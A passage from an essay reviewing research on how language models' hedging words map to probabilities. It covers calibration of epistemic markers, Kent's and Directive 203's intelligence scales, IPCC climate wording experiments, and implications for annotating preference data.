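Yeh and colleagues compared the three models' scores with the human ratings that Tao and colleagues had collected, and found a rank correlation of 0.85. This supports the average scores, although the human examples in the raters' instructions came from the same project as those ratings. It doesn't support the spread of scores, because Tao and colleagues had discarded ratings far from the average. As a result, neither the examples nor the benchmark ratings show how much people differ.

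The spread among the models comes instead from random variation in their output, differences between the three models, and differences between the 20 sentences. Suppose half of all people read a hedge as 85%, like Ruth, and half as 55%, like Daniel. The average is 70% and the standard deviation is 15 points, so α + β is about 8. If the models' scores centre on 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, α + β is about 232, and a phrase that divides people looks almost unambiguous. The models' spread can also overstate the ambiguity. Under the raters' instructions, a sentence should score near 100 if it firmly declines to answer for lack of information, and near 0 if it contains an abstention. A refusal can fit both rules, so models may disagree about it for reasons unrelated to how people read it.

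Matching whole curves makes this worse, because one curve shows the uncertainty in estimating the model's confidence and the other shows how much readers differ in interpreting a hedge. If 16 of 20 repeated answers agree, the estimate has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points; if 80 of 100 agree, it is 4. Collecting more answers would therefore lead the program to look for a hedge with a narrower curve, even though readers' interpretations haven't changed. It would be better to pick the hedge with the right average and the smallest spread among readers.

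The paper's new measure, Faithfulness Divergence, even gives better scores to ambiguous hedges in some cases. It treats the hedge's distribution as a belief, updates it with the outcome, and multiplies the size of the update (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions) by α + β, the sum of the original Beta distribution's parameters. For a wrong answer, a hedge with the distribution Beta(3, 1) scores 1.21 and one with Beta(15, 5) scores 1.44. Lower is better, and both have an average of 75%, so the hedge that readers disagree about more looks less harmful. Expected squared error ranks them the other way, at 0.60 and 0.57. Yeh and colleagues reason that a strongly held wrong belief should be more surprising. That makes sense for one person's belief, but a hedge doesn't mislead one reader any less because another reads it differently.

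### Letting the model's accuracy define the phrase

All of these methods start from how a person or model reads a phrase. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) instead define a phrase by how often the model is right when it uses it. On one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o said "fairly certain" 31 times and was right 20 times, so the phrase stood for 64.5% confidence. They argue that hedges can be useful even if people would read them differently, as long as the model uses them consistently.

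They tested seven models on seven datasets. When they took a phrase's accuracy from one part of a dataset and applied it to another part, calibration error averaged 8 points. When they applied it to a different dataset, the error was 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points for confidence the models stated as a number. The low error within a dataset is weak evidence of skill, because a model that picked hedges at random would also do well, since every hedge would have the same accuracy in both parts.

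The order of the phrases also changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. Some of this variation must be noise, because the researchers included phrases that a model had used as few as ten times. But the correlation was still 0.21 when they required 100 uses. The accuracy of a phrase mostly followed the model's accuracy on the whole dataset, so answers with "probably" were correct more often on easy questions than on hard ones.

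Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, repeated the exercise with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They defined a phrase by the model's internal confidence, estimated from repeated answers, rather than by the model's accuracy. The order of the phrases appeared much more stable, with a correlation of at least 0.68 for most models. Much of this apparent stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, because they had counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase of its own. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one Qwen model and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

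### Consistent and still misleading

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, learned a value for each phrase from whether the answers containing it were correct, and compared these values with averages from earlier studies of people. The learned values include a set for GPT-4o on SciQ.

| Phrase | Learned from GPT-4o's accuracy | Average human reading |
|---|---|---|
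| "Almost certain" | 68% | 92% |
| "I think" | 71% | 63% |
| "Very likely" | 36% | 85% |
| "Likely" | 0% | 66% |

The learned values separated right from wrong answers better than the human averages did. On school maths problems, they raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.41 to around 0.6. The individual values are much less reliable. Duan and colleagues used 300 training questions per dataset, and several phrases, including "because", got exactly the same value as "very likely", which suggests these phrases appeared in very few answers. For GPT-3.5 on medical questions, the learned value was almost 100% for "likely" and 1% for "highly likely".

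The method also pulls the values of similarly spelled phrases towards each other, to stabilise those of rare phrases. It probably compares sequences of three letters, in which case it treats "likely" and "unlikely" as similar.

Suppose, though, that the figure for "very likely" were reliable, and that a model used the phrase for 100 answers on every test and got 36 right each time. A program given that figure could assign each answer a 36% chance of being right, and its calibration error would be zero. A person who reads "very likely" as 85% would be 49 percentage points too confident. Under the scoring rule of Marvin's trivia game, that person would rely on all 100 answers and lose 28 points, while someone who looked everything up would lose none.

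A developer who knows both figures can replace the model's phrase with one that people read as matching the model's accuracy. In Duan and colleagues' table of human readings, the phrase closest to 36% is "uncertain", which explains the paper's title. But the replacement works only while the model's accuracy with the original phrase stays the same, and Liu, Zong and colleagues found that this accuracy varies considerably between kinds of question.

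## Printing numbers beside the words: tests from intelligence and climate reports

If a developer replaces one hedge with another, readers still have to guess what the new one means. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have tried to solve this by giving each phrase an official range of probabilities and showing readers the ranges. Several large experiments have tested this approach, although their participants estimated probabilities rather than judging answers from language models.

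### What "serious possibility" meant in 1951

In March 1951, US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the planning head, who, like his colleagues, had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

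In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls that the disagreement within the board disturbed him even more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The members had worked on the wording together and agreed on it without agreeing on a probability. Two annotators who both approve of an answer containing "probably" may also have different probabilities in mind.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each. They gave this up because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and readers wouldn't have noticed them. They then started from the numbers and chose five levels, with a phrase for each. They left "possible" off the scale. Analysts were to use it only when they couldn't estimate the odds, and never with "serious" or "distinct" in front. That seems sensible, since some readers take "possible" to mean 50% and others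 10%.

Kent also noticed a problem with doubled hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" should mean 75% of 75%, or 56%. Kent thought writers almost never intend this, and that they add "we believe" out of modesty. Readers of a chatbot's "I think it's probably Genoa" also have to decide whether "I think" lowers the probability or is only modesty.

The proposal met considerable resistance. Kent called the opponents "poets". They thought a writer could convey only a general sense of the odds, and they valued phrases like "may well" for suggesting odds without stating them. Kent conceded their point that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise usage however carefully the writer sticks to it. Some colleagues wanted to print the chart inside the back cover of every estimate, but Kent came to think this impractical because analysts kept adding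 synonyms and nobody would forbid the director of the CIA to use a phrase he had just written in. Heard's review of the book *War and Chance* describes Kent's article as something of an admission of defeat after 14 years of campaigning.

### The official scales

US intelligence agencies now have a common scale for hedging words, which is part of Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) in 2015. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has its own scale.

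| Kent (1964) | Directive 203 | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 93%, give or take 6 | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: over 99% |
| – | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: over 90% |
| Probable: 75%, give or take 12 | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: over 66% |
| Chances about even: 50%, give or take 10 | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 30%, give or take 10 | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: under 33% |
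| – | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: under 10% |
| Almost certainly not: 7%, give or take 5 | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% |

Directive 203 also allows a second set of terms, such as "probable" for "likely" and "remote" for "almost no chance". It strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets, and agencies have to train their analysts in the standards every year.

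The scales conflict. An event with a 58% chance is "likely" under Directive 203 but "about as likely as not" to the climate panel, so someone who has learned one scale will misread documents that use the other. The panel's ranges also overlap, because "likely" covers everything above 66%, including what it calls "very likely". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that the European Food Safety Authority uses an adapted version of the panel's scale in which "likely" stops at 90%.

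### Tests with climate reports

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, had 223 people at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the panel intended. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the panel's table with a button. A third group saw the official range beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

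When the sentences contained no numbers, 53% of the best estimates were outside the official range, and the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". With ranges in the sentences, 41% of the estimates were outside, and the medians were 17% for "very unlikely" and 24% for "unlikely". The study may exaggerate the confusion over these phrases, because three of the six sentences that used them contain a double negative, such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". The researchers had reworded some of the panel's sentences to get enough examples.

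A 2014 study by Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016) reports almost 11,000 valid responses in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. Participants read eight sentences, either with access to the panel's table or with a range in every sentence. On average, 27% of best estimates fell within the official range with the table and 40% with the ranges in the text, so most estimates missed the range even when it was in the sentence. For "very likely" the share rose from 19% to 37%, but for "likely" only from 38% to 48%. Readings also became more similar across languages, which suggests that numbers could narrow differences like the one between Italian and Japanese readers.

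The panel's definitions may be part of the problem. Budescu argues that its ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower and more extreme than the ones people have in mind. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, therefore built scales from people's own readings. They set the boundaries using American answers and tested them on Australian and British ones. About 40% of the estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the panel's.

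The new boundaries worked for people who hadn't helped to set them, which is a good sign. But wider ranges also raise this kind of score. If "very likely" officially meant anything above 50%, nearly every reader would agree with the definition but learn very little from it.

### Tests with intelligence reports

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, tested four formats with 924 people, about half of them in Australia. Participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. One group saw no guide to the phrases. A second could open the Directive 203 table through a link, a third could see the numerical range by moving the mouse over the phrase, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase.

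The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, divided by the total span of the two. For example, if a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges overlap by 10 percentage points and together span 19, so the score is 53%.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 32% | 59% |
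| Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears under the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether the words add anything when a numeric range is already given. They showed 1,202 people in Canada and the United States a forecast that half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or that half would die. The forecast called this "likely", gave "a 60% - 90% chance", or did both. For other participants, the word was "unlikely" and the range was 10–40%. Everyone had first seen the NATO scale that these ranges come from, but half of those given only words saw a version without its numbers.

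| Format | Best estimates within NATO's range | Average distance from the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 40% | 21 points |
| Words and numbers | 69% | 14 points |
| Numbers | 69% | 15 points |

The first row covers only people who had seen the scale with its numbers. The differences between the last two rows are not statistically significant, so adding the word to the number did not measurably change agreement.

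In the group that saw only words, the median answer was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though participants had just looked at a scale that puts the two words on opposite sides of 50%. In this group, 37% answered within a point of 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw only numbers. About one in ten in the words group also gave 50% as both the lowest and highest possible value. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people can't translate such phrases into numbers at all. They may also have meant "I don't know", or wanted to finish the survey. Without the answers near 50%, both medians fell within NATO's ranges, though people still agreed with the scale less often when they saw only words.

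Even in the numbers-only group, which had no hedging word to misread, 31% of the best estimates were outside the range that was still on the screen. Carelessness probably explains a good part of this, since about 19% of people across all formats gave a best estimate outside their own lowest and highest values. Some may also have given their own opinion of the civilians' chances. Surveys that find a wide spread of readings presumably contain some of the same noise.

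Putting the numerical range in the sentence instead of a separate table reduced the share of best estimates outside the intended range from 73% to 60% in the 2014 climate study, from 36% to 18% in Wintle and colleagues' study, and from 60% to 31% in Mandel and Irwin's. The improvement may have been smaller for climate reports because the panel's ranges overlap, or because participants already had views about climate change.

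In all of these tests, participants give a number while the printed numbers are on the screen, so they can do well by copying them. Someone who correctly types "75" after reading "60% - 90%" might still make a decision as if the chance were 50%.

### Why a separate table does less

Most people don't look at a separate table of what the words mean in numbers. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, only 47% of those with a link to the table opened it, and those who did opened it for an average of two statements out of eight. That is about 12% of all the statements the group read. The 2014 climate study found almost the same rate, one in eight. When the ranges appeared under the mouse instead, a similar share of people (46%) reported using them, but for more statements, 4.5 on average.

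A range seems to work about equally well in any format, provided that people see it. Brackets raised the average overlap by 34 points. People who used the mouse feature looked up an average of 4.5 of the eight ranges. If each lookup helped as much as brackets did, but only for that statement, they should have gained 34 × 4.5/8, or 19 points. They scored 17 points above the group with no guide. For people who opened the table, the predicted gain was 8.5 points and the actual difference was 12. Both estimates are rough, and people who look things up may be more careful readers anyway.

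Seeing a scale earlier isn't enough for readers to interpret the words as intended. Mandel and Irwin's participants all saw NATO's scale at the start, but they could not see it when they gave their estimates. Those who read forecasts with only words were no more likely to give a best estimate within the official range if their version of the scale had included numbers. Reviewing the scale just before answering helped them, but they still did worse than people who read forecasts with numbers.

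A reader who has forgotten the official range interprets the word as they did before learning it. Weather forecasters' varying readings of "chance" suggest that years of professional practice may not change this.

### Objections to numbers

Many professionals think that a number implies more precision than they have. A range answers much of this objection, since an unsure analyst can write "50–80%". Readers also notice how wide a range is. When Budescu and colleagues printed narrower ranges, the participants' own ranges for "very likely" shrank from 23 points to 11. Words can also mislead, by making a forecast seem vaguer than it is. In the same study, a quarter of the participants who saw no numbers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, which the panel is unlikely to have meant.

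However, a range in brackets is ambiguous. In "likely (60–90%)", the range defines the word, but a reader could easily take it as the analyst's estimate for this particular event. An analyst who thinks the chance is between 70% and 75% can't convey this if the range is fixed. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* suggests dropping the words, so that the range describes only the event. Even then, some ambiguity remains, since "70%" can mean exactly, roughly or at least 70%.

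Unequal numeracy is a more serious concern. In both intelligence experiments, people with better number skills agreed more closely with the official scales. But the correlations were modest, at 0.25 for Wintle and colleagues and between 0.18 and 0.24 for Mandel and Irwin. They also combine several formats, so they don't show that less numerate people would be better off with words. Using a scale to translate words into numbers also takes number skills.

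In several studies cited by Mandel and Irwin, people preferred to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers, so the objection that people prefer words holds only for those giving the probability. Writers find words easier and more natural, which Mandel and Irwin accept as a reason to use them when ease matters more than clarity. That reason has little force for a language model, which can write "about 70%" as easily as "probably".

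Analysts' resistance to printed numbers can fade with use. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added numbers out of ten to its phrases from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members at first feared that readers would think somebody had calculated the figures. According to Barnes, who promoted the change, they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements behind them. But this is one advocate's account of one unit, and Directive 203 may not have been as successful. In an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who worked on thousands of assessments says only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. The analyst thinks seven levels are too many and proposes four.

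### Giving annotators a scale

Applying these results to preference data takes some inference, because choosing between two answers is a different task from estimating a probability. The cheapest option for a developer is to put a scale in the annotation guidelines. The experiments suggest that the scale would help little if annotators had to open a separate document to see it, and more if the range appeared beside each hedge on the screen. But annotators judge far more sentences than the participants did, so they might eventually memorize the scale.

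The choice of scale would affect the labels. Ruth and Daniel both put the chance that Columbus came from Genoa at 85%, so for them the plain answer is 15 points too high. Suppose the guidelines tell them to read "probably" as the middle of its official range. On Kent's scale that is 75%, only 10 points too low, so both choose the hedged answer. Under Directive 203 it is 67.5%, which is 17.5 points too low, so both choose the plain one. Either scale ends their disagreement, but it can replace the variance in their labels with a shared bias.

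Under Directive 203, a claim with an 85% chance should be called "very likely", so Ruth and Daniel are right to mark "probably" down. Their ratings teach the model to follow the scale, which helps users only if they know the scale or already read the words in roughly the same way.

### Putting the number in the answer

A developer could instead have the model write "There is about an 85% chance that Columbus was born in Genoa". Ruth, Daniel and the user would then have no hedging word to interpret. Judging by Mandel and Irwin's results, the model could leave out the word "probably".

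The number still has to be right, and an annotator who doesn't know how strong the evidence for Genoa is can't tell whether 85% is better than 60%. They may choose the answer that sounds more confident. Reward models already favour high confidence ratings, even on wrong answers, so such labels could make the problem worse. The developer would have to give annotators the evidence, or score the numbers separately on questions with known answers.

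Percentages may also suit some conversations badly. A developer could instead show them only to annotators, next to each hedge, and show users just the words. The labels would then reflect whether the intended confidence was appropriate, and the developer could survey ordinary readers to choose words that convey it. The experiments don't show whether people would choose more consistently between answers with percentages added.

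### Checking readings before the work starts

Both of these approaches try to make annotators read hedges alike. A developer could instead measure how annotators already read them. Asking the 28 short questions about strangers that Belem and colleagues used would add little to the cost of hiring an annotator. A few items with explicit percentages would identify inattentive annotators, and a cluster of answers at 50% would need a follow-up question.

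The results would help explain the labels. If annotators who read "probably" as a low probability reject hedged answers no more often than other annotators do, the rejections are more likely due to a shared dislike of hedges than to differences in reading. The developer could also recruit annotators whose readings vary about as much as users' readings do. Excluding everyone with an unusual reading would raise agreement, but it would leave users who share those readings unrepresented among the annotators.

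### When annotators no longer read like users

Training annotators on a scale can make their labels less representative of the people who will use the model. Suppose the guidelines adopt the climate panel's definition and annotators learn to read "very likely" as 95%. They will reward a model for using the phrase when a claim has a 95% chance of being true. But according to Fordham University's summary of the 2014 climate study, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Users who read it that way would underestimate the claim's probability by 25 points. Untrained annotators with the same reading would have preferred a statement with no hedge, which overstates the probability by only 5 points, and the developer could have learned from their labels that the phrase was too weak.

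A scale based on ordinary readings, like Ho and colleagues' scale, would reduce this mismatch for the average user, but not for users whose readings are far from the average. To test whether a scale helps, a developer could randomly assign annotators to guidelines with or without one, then compare their labels with the choices of untrained users who know how strong the evidence for each claim is. If annotators with the scale agreed with each other more, that would be an improvement only if their labels also matched the users' choices at least as well as the other group's labels did.
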